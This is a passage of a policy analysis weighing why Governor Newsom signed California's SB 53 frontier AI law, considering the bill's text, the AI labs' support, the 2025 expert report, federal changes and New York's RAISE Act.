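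But the lighter duties and the labs' warmer response came at the same time, so Newsom may have signed because of the text itself or because its terms had gained the labs' support. The two explanations differ only on whether he would have signed the same text if the labs had still objected.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) may also help explain why Newsom accepted the law. He could present the law as based on evidence, as he had demanded in his veto message. The experts published a draft and received more than 60 submissions before releasing the final report in June. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions. Companies therefore had an early chance to shape the advice that Wiener then followed, so it is hard to separate the experts' influence from the industry's.

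Changes in federal policy may also have mattered. In 2024, Newsom could veto a state bill knowing that the largest developers still had to report safety tests to the federal government. A year later, that requirement was gone, and the Senate had just refused to stop states from regulating AI. These changes would have made a state law more useful even if its text and the labs' positions had stayed the same.

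New York's RAISE Act makes changes in Washington somewhat less important as a general explanation, because the state's governor obtained her changes while the same president was in office. The most useful missing evidence is what Newsom's staff told Wiener while he was writing SB 53. If they asked him to remove particular duties regardless of what the companies thought, the bill's text mattered most. If they asked which companies would accept the bill, the labs had more influence than their public letters can show.
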